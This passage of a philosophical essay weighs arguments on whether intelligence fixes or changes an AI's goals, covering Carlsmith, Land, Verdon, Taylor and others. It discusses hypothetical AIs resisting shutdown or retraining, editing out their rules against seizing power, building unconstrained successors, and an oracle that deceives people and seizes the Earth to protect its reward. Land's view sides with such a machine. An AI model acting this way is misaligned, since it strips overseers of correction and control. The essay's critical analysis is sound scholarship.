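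This picture is less tidy than the one with Gandhi, because the AI's goals may shift a good deal before they become fixed at the end of the process. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how people turn means into ends. Someone who drives to the grocery store a hundred times may grow fond of the route and miss it after moving away. Land's miser comes to love money in much the same way. If trained AIs form goals in similarly messy ways, some might come to want intelligence for its own sake.

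Yudkowsky and Soares give no reason to rule this out, but they give a reason to expect the opposite in one important case. An AI might acquire a drive like curiosity in training, which leads it to explore even when it has no use for what it finds. As it became more capable, it could calculate when new information was worth having. The drive would then be a crude substitute for the calculation, and the AI might remove it unless it had also become fond of being curious. An AI that began by valuing knowledge for its own sake would then value it only as a means.

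### Carlsmith's objection

Carlsmith agrees that AIs built with current methods may well have strange motives. He also accepts that a powerful AI would create a nearly worthless world if it pursued slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could. But he thinks developers need an AI that follows instructions and refuses to "go rogue", not one they would trust to run the universe. For him, going rogue includes taking over the world and resisting shutdown or changes to its values.

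Such an AI would judge an action by its kind as well as its results. A person who refuses to lie on principle will tell the truth now even if this means telling five lies later. An AI that followed instructions on principle in the same way would let its developers retrain it, even if it would follow fewer instructions afterwards. Gandhi's reasoning gives it no motive to resist, because it is not trying to maximize instruction-following.

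Carlsmith thinks motives of this kind can be slightly wrong without being dangerous. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The AI could still be safe if the two also matched in the dangerous situations it actually met. Similarly, image classifiers make mistakes no human would make, but they are still reliable enough to use on many new pictures. Carlsmith says Yudkowsky and Soares have shown that an AI's motives will be imperfect, but not that the imperfections will lead it to seize power.

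Yudkowsky and Soares call an AI "corrigible" if it reliably cooperates with people who are trying to correct it. They proposed corrigibility as a research goal in 2014, but now doubt that anyone can train it into an AI so that it lasts through the transition to superintelligence. An intelligent system solves hard problems by finding ways around obstacles, including ways its programmers never thought of. If a safety rule gets in the way of its goal, the same skill will help it get around the rule.

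An AI that can modify itself might remove a rule against seizing power. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Foom and doom 2* compares such rules to a person's disgust at picking up insects. You might be content to let someone else pick them up for you, and if the disgust kept you from something important, you might want to be rid of it. An AI could similarly edit out its reluctance to seize power, or build another machine without it.

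This depends on whether the AI's rules cover changes to itself. Carlsmith would have developers tell the AI not to create successors that ignore its instructions, and an AI that took this seriously would refuse to build one, just as it would refuse to lie. He admits that an AI with a strong long-term goal might still find some harmful plan that its rules do not forbid. He is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, because developers can limit these systems' opportunities to go rogue.

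Carlsmith also argues that if bad behaviour by current AIs is evidence that the problem is hard, then good behaviour in unfamiliar situations should count as evidence that it is easier. One reader replied that an AI that cared only about reward would also behave well as long as it could not escape its developers' control. Good behaviour today therefore supports Carlsmith's hopes for AIs that remain under control, but it is much weaker evidence about an AI that is free to rewrite itself.

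## Land and other accelerationists: intelligence as its own end

Nick Land made his case that intelligence becomes its own end mostly in short, combative posts on his blog, *Xenosystems*, beginning in 2013. The posts overlap, and Land seldom states his premises, but they contain several separate arguments, some much better than others.

In "Against Orthogonality", which *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes, Land describes the view he opposes as the claim that "values are transcendent in relation to intelligence". He means that a mind's goals lie outside its thinking and direct it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, however, leaves open whether thinking helped to form a mind's goals. An argument that thinking can influence every goal could therefore succeed without refuting Bostrom.

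Michael Anissimov, a neoreactionary who had worked at MIRI, wrote that the economy should serve something beyond itself. Land replied in "Monkey Business" that modern economies had already reversed means and ends, so that growing productive resources was now the end and satisfying human wants a means to it. He thought anyone who wanted to undo this reversal was defending stupidity.

### A process that grows in order to grow

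In his introduction to accelerationism, Land begins by distinguishing negative from positive feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback to bring the temperature back when it drifts. In positive feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction. Land thinks commerce and industry have driven each other this way throughout modern history, as trade pays for machines and the machines make more goods to trade. He concludes that the process "has no conceivable meaning beside self-amplification" and that humanity is only its temporary host.

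For Land, this is more than an analogy for artificial intelligence. According to *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, a profile in the magazine The New World, he has long believed that "capitalism is AI". In a 1993 essay he described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence. On this view, engineers who build thinking machines are continuing a process that markets started centuries ago.

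Other accelerationists wanted to keep the technology but get rid of capitalism, and Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a left-wing manifesto arguing for this in 2013. Land answered that anything able to feed acceleration consistently must be capital, so a left-wing version could never gain momentum. But this makes his claim true by definition. If a socialist state doubled the speed of its research every year, Land would have to count the state as capital too, and we would learn nothing about which institutions are likely to grow.

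So far, Land has described feedback, not what any agent wants. He compares modernity to a hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off a fusion reaction. The products of each reaction drive more of it, but the bomb doesn't want to explode, and the explosion ends when the fuel runs out. Even if Land is right about the economy, he needs a further argument to show what a superintelligent machine would want.

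### Where final values come from

One such argument is Land's claim that Omohundro's drives are the only real purposes. It has three premises:

1. Every final value that nature has produced began as a means to something else and then outgrew that role.
2. Nothing outside nature can supply a purpose.
3. The means that help with almost any goal are the ones on Omohundro's list.

Land concludes that everything an agent wants for its own sake is an exaggerated form of one of these drives. He argues that an advanced machine would have no reason to treat its goals as anything else, and would pursue the drives directly.

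Pollack accepts that love, loyalty and a sense of justice may have helped social mammals pass on their genes, but he rejects the second premise as a statement of faith. In *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Pollack writes that Land may believe that nothing beyond nature has a purpose for us, but he cannot know it. If Land is right, nobody can tell Pollack that he is wrong to care about the happiness of human societies or about loving his neighbour.

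Land appeals to evolution to deny the authority of ordinary human values, but the desire for intelligence also evolved. If an evolutionary origin discredits the love of children, it also discredits the love of thinking.

The first premise also conflates two kinds of change. Land's miser turns a means into an end. For our ancestors, loving their children was never a means to anything. Those who loved their children left more descendants, but natural selection has no goals, so no instrumental goal became a final one. Only people like the miser offer a precedent for a machine that first pursues intelligence to make paperclips and later pursues it for its own sake. Such people exist, but most people who seek money do not become misers.

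Even if we grant the premise, it explains only where a value came from, not what the value is now. Adoptive parents know that their child doesn't carry their genes, and they may know exactly why evolution made humans fond of children, but very few conclude that they never really cared about the child. Land writes as if a value's original function were its true content, and he gives no reason to think so.

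The history of human values seems to count against his conclusion. If useful things tend to become final values, they have become many different ones, including children, money, music and chess. A machine rewarded in training for making paperclips might come to value paperclips for their own sake in the same way. Land needs a reason why intelligence in particular would win out over other values, and his main one is that minds devoted to improving themselves would outcompete others.

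Some of Land's defenders argue instead that curiosity and the desire for complexity increase with intelligence, from a thermostat to a mosquito, a rat, a chimpanzee and a human being. If the trend continues, a superintelligence should want above all else to think.

The trend is real enough among animals, but most of these animals are related, and all of them had to find food and avoid predators in a world they did not understand, which curiosity helps with. Chess programs developed differently, and the best play far better than any human while showing no interest in anything else. People of equal ability can also differ enormously in how much they enjoy thinking, so the case against the trend does not depend only on chess programs, which a defender could dismiss as too narrow.

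Some people find Land's conclusion frightening. He replies that if a machine that follows only Omohundro's drives would destroy us, we have reason to fear it, but that does not show it will never exist. He is right, but by the same reasoning, the arrival of such a machine would not show that we ought to welcome it.

### A mind that can think about its goals

Land wrote "Stupid Monsters" in response to an interview in which Bostrom again brought up the paperclip maximiser. Land thought it absurd that something could be intelligent enough to take over the world yet too stupid to question paperclips.

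Land begins by observing that something has to drive thinking, so an intelligent mind must in some sense want to think. A highly intelligent mind also improves its own thinking, which makes its activity "(irreducibly) an action upon itself". Land therefore sees no part of the mind that could remain outside this process, and no way for it to keep an order to make paperclips without examining it.

The argument's first step is a problem because a mind needs a motive for thinking, but it can be any motive. Students revise for exams in subjects they dislike, and some do very well. The paperclip machine could likewise think in order to make paperclips. Land might reply that a mind willing to stop thinking was never fully intelligent, but then he would only be using "intelligent" to mean "devoted to thinking".

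Examining a goal doesn't always lead someone to give it up. As Yudkowsky argued, a paperclip machine would judge its goal by how many paperclips it would produce. Land's argument works only if thinking itself provides a new standard for judging goals. He seems to believe that it does, but the post doesn't explain how.

Land also argues from history that a mind cannot be enslaved to a purpose outside itself. Natural selection favored creatures that spread their genes, yet it produced people who use contraception. Moses tried to bind a people to a set of commandments, and Land considers the results no better.

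Yudkowsky and Soares make the same comparison with natural selection. Human beings are decent evidence that a powerful process can shape a mind without giving it the intended goal, but poor evidence that a mind which escapes its original purpose will devote itself to intelligence. Most people who stopped living to spread their genes took up families, religions, careers, football and many other things rather than devoting themselves to thought.

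Land also draws evidence from biology. Large, independent brains were missing from the record of life until a few million years ago, and he takes this as a sign that genes could not keep such brains under control. There are simpler explanations. Brains use a great deal of energy, so natural selection keeps them small unless the benefits outweigh the energy they use. An animal that cannot learn much from others must work out nearly everything for itself, so it may soon reach a point where a bigger brain would not help it find enough extra food to fuel that brain. Once our ancestors could pass on what they had learned, the same increase in brain size brought far greater benefits.

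One can defend a weaker version of the argument with a different picture of the mind. Imagine a machine with a fixed component that scores each possible future, and many other components that predict, plan and learn. The scoring component never improves, while the others grow more capable, develop habits and aims of their own, and eventually learn to bypass the scores. The original goal then no longer controls the machine, even though nobody has refuted it, somewhat as a person on a diet still feels hunger but doesn't act on it.

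This could happen, and it resembles the shifting goals that Yudkowsky and Soares expect in trained AIs. But the cleverer components could have almost any goal, so while the weaker version accounts for how a machine might lose the goal of making paperclips, we can't use it to predict what goal would replace it.

Land also tends to write as if a mind could have only one ultimate goal, but people often want several things for their own sake. Two friends may hope to know each other for the rest of their lives and, as part of that, hope that both will keep learning and changing, because otherwise they would run out of things to say. They want intellectual growth for its own sake, and they also want the friendship. A mind could likewise keep improving itself forever and still care about its friends. Land would need to show that one of these desires must eventually eliminate the other.

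### Land's version of the pill

In "Will-to-Think", Land objects to the pill in the usual story about Gandhi. In Land's version, the pill will make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it may also change what he wants, perhaps radically. He can't check the changes in advance, because only someone who has taken the pill could follow the reasoning that leads to them.

Land calls the desire to take this pill the will-to-think. If Gandhi refuses it to protect his present values, he must trust something other than intelligence to tell him what is right. Land asks whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" and says any answer but no is self-contradictory and will not last.

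He supports this with two arguments. The first is that Gandhi's confidence in his present values is itself a product of thinking, so it seems odd to rely on the small amount of thinking Gandhi has done and refuse the much larger amount on offer. The second is that anyone who considers whether to follow the will-to-think has already begun to follow it.

The second point is clever but proves little. A person can spend an evening deciding whether to do a doctorate without enrolling in one. Similarly, we can think about how much to think, decide that we have done enough, and stop.

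Land also explicitly treats Gandhi's choice as one between only two options, but Gandhi has others. He could look for a way of becoming more intelligent that was less likely to change his values, or take a tenth of the pill and see what happened. He could first study ethics to find out whether it makes sense to call some values better than others, or try to work out which ways of thinking usually lead to sound conclusions. None of this would show distrust of intelligence, since he would be thinking more carefully than if he just swallowed the pill.

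Defenders of Land reply that the pill was never meant to be realistic. They argue that all these careful alternatives involve a lot of thinking, which in practice will change what Gandhi values, so choosing one of them only means taking the pill more slowly.

But the speed of the change matters, because someone who changes his mind in small steps can examine each step before he takes the next, and can stop if he doesn't like where he is going. Land's pill removes this ability. Thinking also does not always change people's values. Some philosophers study ethics for years, decide that there are no moral facts, and keep the values they had before. They may be mistaken, but they show that one cannot assume thinking will change a person's values.

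Another defence appeals to our own past. Early humans would not have understood representative democracy, and might have been horrified by much of modern life. If, to protect their values, they had refused to become more intelligent, we would not be here, and we are surely glad they didn't.

We are, but it is hard to see what this proves. Creatures nearly always approve of their own values. If the pill turned Gandhi into a brilliant murderer, he too would be glad he had taken it. To judge whether a change was an improvement, we would need a reason other than the approval of the person it produced.

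Nor does taking the pill show that Gandhi trusts intelligence above everything else. Suppose he expects to save 1,000 lives if he refuses it. If he takes it and keeps his values he will save 10,000, and if he takes it and comes to enjoy killing he will kill 10,000. With a probability p that his values change in this way, he can expect the following number of lives saved:

(1 − p) × 10,000 − p × 10,000 = 10,000 − 20,000p

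This is more than 1,000 whenever p is less than 45 per cent. At 30 per cent, for example, he can expect to save 4,000. So when the risk is below 45 per cent, he should take the pill for the sake of the values it puts at risk. Land's prediction differs from Yudkowsky's only at higher risks, where a Gandhi with the will-to-think would still take the pill, even at 99 per cent.

Land's question is also ambiguous. We might trust a more intelligent mind to know what is right if it tried to find out, without trusting it to try or to act on what it found. A fraudster's intelligence, for example, doesn't make him a better guide to our savings. Land can resolve the ambiguity if intelligence always brings the right aims with it, but that is what the pill was supposed to help him prove.

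Land's argument does succeed against the complacent view that we should fix human values exactly as they are today and build a machine to pursue them forever. Most of us have never thought about how we would like distant galaxies to be arranged, or what we would owe to a mind that could copy itself a million times. Our present values do not answer such questions, and we can only answer them by thinking, which may change us.

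### Pythia and Negarestani's reply

Land's "Pythia Unbound" is named after the priestess who delivered the oracles at Delphi. Bostrom and other writers on AI use "oracle" for a machine that only answers questions, which some people have thought would be safe to build. Land took up a scenario in which such a machine gets a reward whenever somebody presses a button. It tricks people into giving it the means to act in the world, seizes the Earth to protect the button, and then turns to the problem of the Sun's eventual expansion. The story is a warning about instrumental convergence, but Land sided with the machine.

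Land used the name Pythia again at the end of "Will-to-Think", for intelligence that is subordinate to nothing else. He argued that we will need Pythia to get whatever we consistently want, and that Pythia is therefore what we really want.

Reza Negarestani, an Iranian philosopher long at odds with Land, attacked this inference in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025). He points out that he needs oxygen to write, but it does not follow that he really wants oxygen and not writing. Land changes the meaning of "want" during the argument. It first refers to a goal, then to something we need to reach any goal, and finally to our true desire.

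Land tried to support the inference with an idea from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who observed that indirect methods of production often yield more. A fisherman who spends a week making a net catches nothing that week but far more afterwards. Negarestani accepts the economics but answers that the net is still for catching fish, and that making a method more indirect does not make it an end in itself. If every route to what we want passes through Pythia, he thinks we should demand a say in how it operates or look for a way around it.

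The same objection applies to Land's more recent remarks. The New World reports that he has been discussing Omohundro's drives on podcasts, where he says that survival and resource acquisition lead quickly to "maximisation of cognitive ability". He calls this drive "transcendental". Since Kant, philosophers have often used that word for whatever makes something else possible, and intelligence probably does make it possible to achieve most difficult goals. Omohundro and Bostrom would agree, since this is their argument for treating intelligence as a means.

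Negarestani is equally critical of Land's appeal to competition. He writes that even if self-improving minds defeat all the others, their victory wouldn't show that they deserved to win. He also distinguishes the fact that a trait survived from the claim that it survived because of what it did. The winners of some future contest may be highly intelligent, but they will have other traits too, and we would need to know what the alternatives were and what eliminated them before we could say that they won because of their intelligence. Land tends to assume that whatever the winners have in common is the reason they won.

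Land's frequent accusation that his critics are defending the comforts of apes doesn't fit Negarestani. For Negarestani, being human means taking part in the practice of giving reasons and correcting oneself, and he expects this practice to change human beings beyond recognition. He would extend it to machines. An artificial agent that could commit itself to standards and revise them would be entitled to recognition, and people would have no right to use it as a tool. He objects that Land wants to hand authority to a process that nobody can question.

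A defender could reply that the role of reasons is itself in dispute. Vincent Le, whom Negarestani discusses, suggests that superior intelligences will remove our illusions more effectively than any human debate, and that we can only wait to see which of our ideas deserved to survive. Negarestani finds this self-defeating because Le gives a reason to ignore reasons.

That seems fair, but it mostly concerns what we should approve of. Land also makes a prediction, and a machine might give up everything for intelligence whether or not it could justify itself to anybody. Negarestani says that "Intelligence that cannot be rendered intelligible is not intelligence", which would mean that such a machine isn't intelligent. But this is only a decision about how to use the word, and it wouldn't make the machine any less dangerous.

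Some of Land's admirers, including lumpenspace, argue from the value of intelligence rather than from the idea that winners deserve to win. They think a universe devoted to increasing intelligence would be good and a universe of paperclips worthless, because, they say, intelligence is the only thing we know of that can create new kinds of value.

This is the most attractive part of the accelerationist view. But a process that increased intelligence forever might produce only the means to increase it further. It may then have no value, just as a factory may have no value when it makes nothing. Some defenders reply that they prefer values many different minds could share, and that more minds could agree on intelligence than on family life or the beauty of a particular coast. That may be true, but almost every agent also has a use for energy, and hardly anyone thinks energy is what makes life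 worth living.

### Effective accelerationism and the physics of energy use

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on social media in 2022 and is much more optimistic. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and posted as Beff Jezos. The movement found sympathy among investors. Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* quotes the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" by venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants people to deliberately advance technology so that "the techno-capital upward spiral continues forever". Andreessen has named Land as one of the patron saints of techno-optimism, although The New World notes that Land would deny being any kind of optimist.

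Verdon argues from thermodynamics. The universe as a whole moves toward greater entropy, which roughly means that energy spreads out and becomes less able to do work. According to Verdon, physics favours arrangements of matter that are good at capturing useful energy and using it up. Life is one such arrangement, and civilisations with markets and machines are better ones. An intelligent civilisation can find energy that a less intelligent one would miss, so we should expect intelligence to grow. Verdon thinks we should help it grow, and he measures progress by how much energy a civilisation can use.

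He owes much of this to the physicist Jeremy England, who in 2013 derived a lower limit on the entropy that anything must produce when it copies itself. If it copies itself at a rate g and falls apart at a rate δ, then for each copy

heat released / kT + change in internal entropy ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here T is the temperature of the surroundings, k is Boltzmann's constant, and the internal entropy is measured in units of k. A process that gives off a lot of heat is hard to reverse, because the scattered heat would have to flow back in exactly the right way. Something that multiplies quickly and seldom falls apart runs strongly in one direction, so it must produce entropy.

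Ignoring any change in its internal entropy, a molecule that copies itself about once an hour and lasts about four years must release at least 10.5 kT of heat per copy, because four years is about 35,000 hours and ln(35,000) is about 10.5. A molecule that copied itself at the same speed but lasted 30 million years would have to release at least 26 kT per copy.

This is a minimum, like the least amount of fuel that can get a car up a hill. It does not imply that burning more fuel gets the car there faster, or that wasteful cars will replace economical ones. In the example, the fragile molecule can multiply just as quickly as the tough one on less energy.

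England's later idea of "dissipative adaptation" is closer to what Verdon needs. Suppose an outside source of energy keeps shaking a collection of particles. Occasionally they fall into an arrangement that absorbs energy especially well and then gives it off as heat. The change is hard to undo, so over time the particles may come to look designed to absorb energy from that source. England proposed this as part of an explanation of how lifelike structures could form without design.

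Even here, how likely the particles are to reach an arrangement depends on its stability and how easily they can get to it from their current one, as well as on absorbing more energy. Some driven systems behave differently. In 2021, England and colleagues described small robots that flapped their arms and bumped into one another inside a ring. The robots tended to settle into patterns in which they jostled one another least, and the researchers could predict these patterns without assuming that the group would use as much energy as possible.

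Nothing in this physics refers to intelligence. A forest fire uses up a lot of energy without being intelligent, and an electric kettle runs on about 2,000 watts, a hundred times as much as a human brain. Better thinking often uses less energy, since a computer that can do the same calculation with a tenth of the power is an improvement. Land himself described intelligence in terms of local reductions in entropy, which is a more promising starting point. Living things are interesting because of their order, which they maintain by exporting disorder to their surroundings.

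Verdon could reply that he means the long run, in which a brain may lead to power stations and eventually to machines around the Sun, while a kettle will not. That is a reasonable claim about what intelligent beings might do, but the argument now depends on what they want and how they compete with one another, which England's equations don't describe.

A physical tendency toward greater energy use gives people little reason to promote it. Water tends to run downhill, but nobody thinks we have a duty to dig channels for it. If physics guarantees that civilisations will use more and more energy, Verdon's followers need not do anything to bring that about. If it doesn't, people can choose whether to use more, and they will want to know what the energy is for.

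Many members of the movement would say that growth is for human prosperity, an ordinary goal that makes growth a means again. Verdon's own principles are less reassuring, since he has no particular loyalty to biological life as the form intelligence should take.

We cannot infer from thermodynamics what the machines that replaced us would care about. A machine that wanted paperclips and one that wanted only to think would both surround the Sun with solar collectors. Both could turn the same amount of sunlight into waste heat, so a physicist measuring that heat from outside could not tell them apart.

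## Taylor and others: intelligence changes values without one destination

Jessica Taylor argues in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) that a mind's goals change as it learns, but that other minds that learn just as much end up with different goals. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expects a mind to keep its goal as it becomes more intelligent, and Land expects it to end up wanting intelligence itself.

Land never stated his position as a precise thesis, so Taylor wrote one, the diagonality thesis, which is that final goals "tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases". She rejects it, and also rejects strong orthogonality, which she takes to imply that an agent's goals are basically independent of its intelligence. In her obliqueness thesis, she adds that most minds do not divide neatly into beliefs that change with thinking and values that don't.

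### Untidy preferences

Defenders of orthogonality often appeal to ideal agents, which can have any utility function. Taylor objects that nothing could calculate the ideal choice in a complicated world, so the argument assumes an extremely high level of intelligence. Real agents have preferences that don't fit any utility function. She thinks the threat of exploitation pushes them towards having one as they become more intelligent. If so, intelligence and values are correlated, because orderly preferences will be rare among dim agents and the norm among brilliant ones.

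This correlation is only about the form of an agent's preferences. A machine whose goal is paperclips and one whose goal is staples could both become more orderly without their goals becoming more alike. Taylor's argument also relies on the claim that exploitation makes agents orderly, a claim Bales found weaker than Omohundro had thought.

The view that intelligence changes values without leading them to one destination looks more plausible if we ask how an agent's preferences become consistent. Omohundro's traveller drives endlessly round three cities because its preferences form a circle. Consistency requires those preferences to change but doesn't determine how, since reversing any one of the three would break the circle. The traveller's favourite city could then be Memphis, New York or Chicago, depending on which preference changed.

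### Trading beliefs against values

Taylor also argues that we cannot fully separate an agent's beliefs from its values by watching what it does. Suppose a farmer values every tonne of grain equally and thinks next year is equally likely to be wet or dry. Rice would yield 100 tonnes in a wet year and 20 in a dry one, while wheat would yield 60 and 50.

A second farmer thinks a wet year has a probability of 2/3 and a dry year 1/3. She also values food differently, at 3/4 of a point per tonne in a wet year and 3/2 points in a dry one.

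| | Expected value of rice | Expected value of wheat |
|---|---|---|
| First farmer | 1/2 × 100 + 1/2 × 20 = 60 | 1/2 × 60 + 1/2 × 50 = 55 |
| Second farmer | 2/3 × 75 + 1/3 × 30 = 60 | 2/3 × 45 + 1/3 × 75 = 55 |

Both plant rice, and they would agree about any other crop too. The second farmer gives a wet year a higher probability than the first does but cares less about it, and these differences cancel, since 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. For a dry year, her lower probability cancels her greater concern, since 1/3 × 3/2 = 1/2.

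Taylor's general version takes any statement e about the world, doubles the weight of every world w in which e is true, and halves the utilities there:

P′(w) ∝ P(w) × (1 + [e(w)])

U′ = U / (1 + [e(w)])

The bracket [e(w)] equals 1 if e is true in w and 0 otherwise. With two equally likely worlds, this gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 and multiplies utilities by 1/2 and 1. Multiplying the utilities in both worlds by a further 3/2 gives the second farmer's numbers without changing any choice.

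More evidence would not help us tell the farmers apart. Suppose they both hear a forecast that is twice as likely before a wet year as before a dry one. The first farmer's probability for a wet year rises to 2/3 and the second's to 4/5. For each crop, the second farmer's expected value is now nine tenths of the first's, so they still rank the crops the same way.

The example proves that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce exactly the same choices, but not that learning changes anyone's values. After the forecast, both farmers revised their probabilities, and neither changed how much they valued a tonne of food. The trade also works only because the second farmer cares what kind of year it is. If we knew that an agent valued a tonne equally in every year, we could rule out the second description. An engineer who could read a paperclip machine's code might find a rule that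 counted every paperclip equally in all circumstances.

Taylor considers this argument weaker than the one about limited agents. She anticipates the reply that an agent's starting assumptions might stay fixed along with its values, while only its other beliefs change. Her answer relies on logical induction, a procedure for giving probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. A growing number of programs bet on the statements, and a theorem prover settles the bets when it can. No proof will ever settle some of these statements, so the procedure could end up giving them almost any probability. They are hard to identify in advance, and their probabilities keep shifting to fit those of the other statements, which makes them less fixed than they might seem. If a symbol in the statements stood for utility, the system's judgements of value would shift too.

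A machine could work like this, but its designers might instead connect the same procedure to a fixed rule for counting paperclips. Further thought would then change only the machine's estimates of how many paperclips each plan would produce. This reply assumes that the machine will continue to identify paperclips correctly.

### Goals stated in concepts that learning replaces

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines a machine that models the world using classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the machine switches to quantum physics, its new description of the world may not mention atoms at all. This is an ontology change, a change in the basic concepts used to state the machine's goal. Gandhi's reason for refusing the pill doesn't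 solve this problem, because even if the machine aims to keep its goal, it first has to work out what keeping it would mean.

Programmers could avoid the problem by giving the machine a goal about its own sensory data, which stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because programmers care about the world outside the machine. A machine whose only goal concerned a thermometer's reading might heat the thermometer instead of the room.

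He therefore tried to translate a goal from one model of the world to another. In his example, a machine models its world as a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. A program searched for translations in both directions that let each model predict the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible. The best of ten runs matched the ends of the old corridor with the ends of the new one, and split the new middle place about equally between the two old middle places. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and every other place had 0, as one would hope.

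That goal was easy to translate. If the goal had instead been to stand in the third of the four places, the same translation would have given the fourth of the five places a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5. Standing in the middle place would then have counted as about half a success, whereas the original goal allowed no partial success.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Taylor finds the existing solutions unsatisfying and doubts that a good one exists. Translation is hard because new theories in physics don't always keep the old one and add detail, so old concepts have to be stretched to fit. A machine could look for the translation that stretched them least, but it would need a way to measure stretching, and Taylor thinks choosing one is more like having a preference than making a discovery. Two machines that start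 with the same goal and learn the same new physics might therefore end up with different goals.

Some concepts are safer than this suggests. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable accounts for everything that separate parts of the world have in common. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the first agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second's if and only if any single part is also enough to determine the first variable's value.

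Temperature meets this condition. In a gas at equilibrium, every large chunk has the same temperature, and once we know it, we learn nothing more about one chunk from the details of another. The bias of a loaded die does not meet the condition, at least for single rolls, because although the bias explains everything the rolls have in common, we cannot work it out from one roll.

So de Blanc's machine could probably keep its goal. But the theorem requires the agents to agree about the relevant observations and how to divide them into parts, and concepts that meet the condition do not always exist. Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that different neural networks largely converge on common internal representations, and they observe that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. This is good evidence that moderately different minds share ordinary concepts, but weaker evidence that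 minds far more intelligent than ours would share them.

Taylor's strongest argument against strong orthogonality is that an agent's ontology can change, which might make goals that depend on fragile concepts especially hard to keep pursuing. But this does little to support Land's view, since nothing in quantum physics would turn a goal about temperature into a goal about intelligence.

### Noticing that cases are alike

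People sometimes change their values without learning any new facts. Taylor lists several surprising conclusions about value that she says are more common among people who have thought about them longer. One is that most people are much too cautious about bets.

Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however much money they had. If they maximise expected utility and value each extra dollar less than the one before, then the value they place on an extra dollar must fall by at least an eleventh each time they become $210 richer. After fifty such steps, they would be $10,500 richer and would value an extra dollar less than a hundredth as much as they did at the start. Hardly anyone values money like that, so a person who follows the argument may start to accept small bets like this one.

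A defender of orthogonality could say that this person has only found a better way to get what they already wanted, which is plausible for bets but less so for some moral arguments. The philosopher Peter Singer argued that ignoring a starving child far away is like walking past a child drowning in a pond. Some people who accepted this began to give away much of their income, and they seem to care about something they were once indifferent to.

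However, the comparison does not show which attitude to change. Someone could make their attitudes consistent by caring more about the distant child or less about the drowning one. Taylor's evidence that reflection leads people toward particular conclusions is also weak, because people who spend years on such puzzles are unusual to begin with and often learn their views from one another.

### Why ideal rationality allows many destinations

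Taylor spends little time on diagonality because she expects few of her readers to believe it. Her main objection is that even the theory of ideal rationality does not specify a utility function, or what probabilities an agent should start with for claims that nobody can test. For example, two perfect reasoners could disagree forever about what lies in a region too distant for any signal to reach them, and one could want paperclips while the other wants staples. If growing more intelligent means coming closer to this ideal, agents will become more consistent but could still have very different goals.

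Armstrong argues that for all superintelligent machines to end up with the same few goals, any group that wanted to build one with a different goal would have to fail, even if it knew about the convergence and did everything possible to prevent it. He also asks why failures should make machines' goals more alike. If designers often miss their target, accidents and bugs might make the goals more varied.

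Taylor's argument proves less than it may seem to, because diagonality is a claim about what tends to happen. White has twenty legal first moves in chess, but strong players nearly always choose one of about four because they want to win. Similarly, competition between machines might favour a narrow range of goals even though rationality allows many.

Taylor does expect a strong tendency of some kind. She guesses that the relationship between intelligence and values is only about three degrees from diagonal, which puts her nearer to Land than to Yudkowsky. But she admits she does not know exactly what this number measures.

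### What remains of orthogonality

Evidence that intelligent agents usually change their values does not refute the weak form of the orthogonality thesis, which is only a claim about what is possible. Arbital even allows that some designs suit only some goals. Taylor still has some doubts about the weak form, because a few goals, such as pleasing the gods of Olympus, may make no sense in an accurate picture of the world.

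Taylor interprets the strong form as a claim about the length of computer programs:

length of agent ≈ length of its intelligence + length of its goal + a constant

She thinks this is false because a goal can reuse concepts that the machine already needs for thinking, which makes some combinations shorter than others. Under a common way of assigning probabilities to programs, each extra bit of length halves a program's probability. A goal that needs 20 more bits than another is therefore about a million times less likely.

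If Taylor is right about length, that would matter a great deal for predicting which machines will exist. But it wouldn't refute Yudkowsky's strong thesis, which is about whether a strange goal makes a mind less capable, because an extra 20 bits in a program of many billions would hardly make the machine worse at anything.

Obliqueness does not make advanced AI safe. If machines' values change in different directions as they learn, they may end up far from anything people want. Taylor agrees that an alignment problem would remain, but she told one reader that it would matter less because people would have less influence over the result. She prefers to limit changes in values during modest increases in intelligence and not worry about controlling the distant future. This may be sensible advice for people improving their own thinking, but for people deciding whether to build a superintelligent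 machine, values that might change unpredictably are hardly more reassuring than a fixed goal that is wrong.

### Knowledge and values that evolved together

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues from evolution against separating intelligence from values. Animals learned about the world in order to survive in it, so they mainly notice what matters to them. A bat, for example, uses echolocation to distinguish insects to catch from obstacles to avoid. Heylighen argues that any real intelligence needs values to determine what is relevant. Without them, it would have to consider every possible course of action, and there are far too many. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in about 4 × 10^88 ways, more than the number of particles in the universe.

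He thinks large language models avoid this problem because they learn human values and knowledge together, from the same texts. If someone asked one to design a system to make as many paperclips as possible, it would not propose using human flesh, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible answer.

Heylighen is right that an intelligent system must ignore most possibilities, but it does not need human values to do so. Chess programs also ignore nearly all of those 10^88 games, and they select moves to consider by whether they help to win. A paperclip machine could likewise learn what is relevant to making paperclips. The fact that two abilities evolved together also does not show that they must stay together. Sonar works much like a bat's echolocation, but engineers have built it for fishing boats and submarines. Heylighen's argument is more convincing as an explanation of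 why a system trained on human writing may start out with roughly human values, but it does not show that the system would keep them if later training rewarded something else.

### Whether intelligence would discover moral truths

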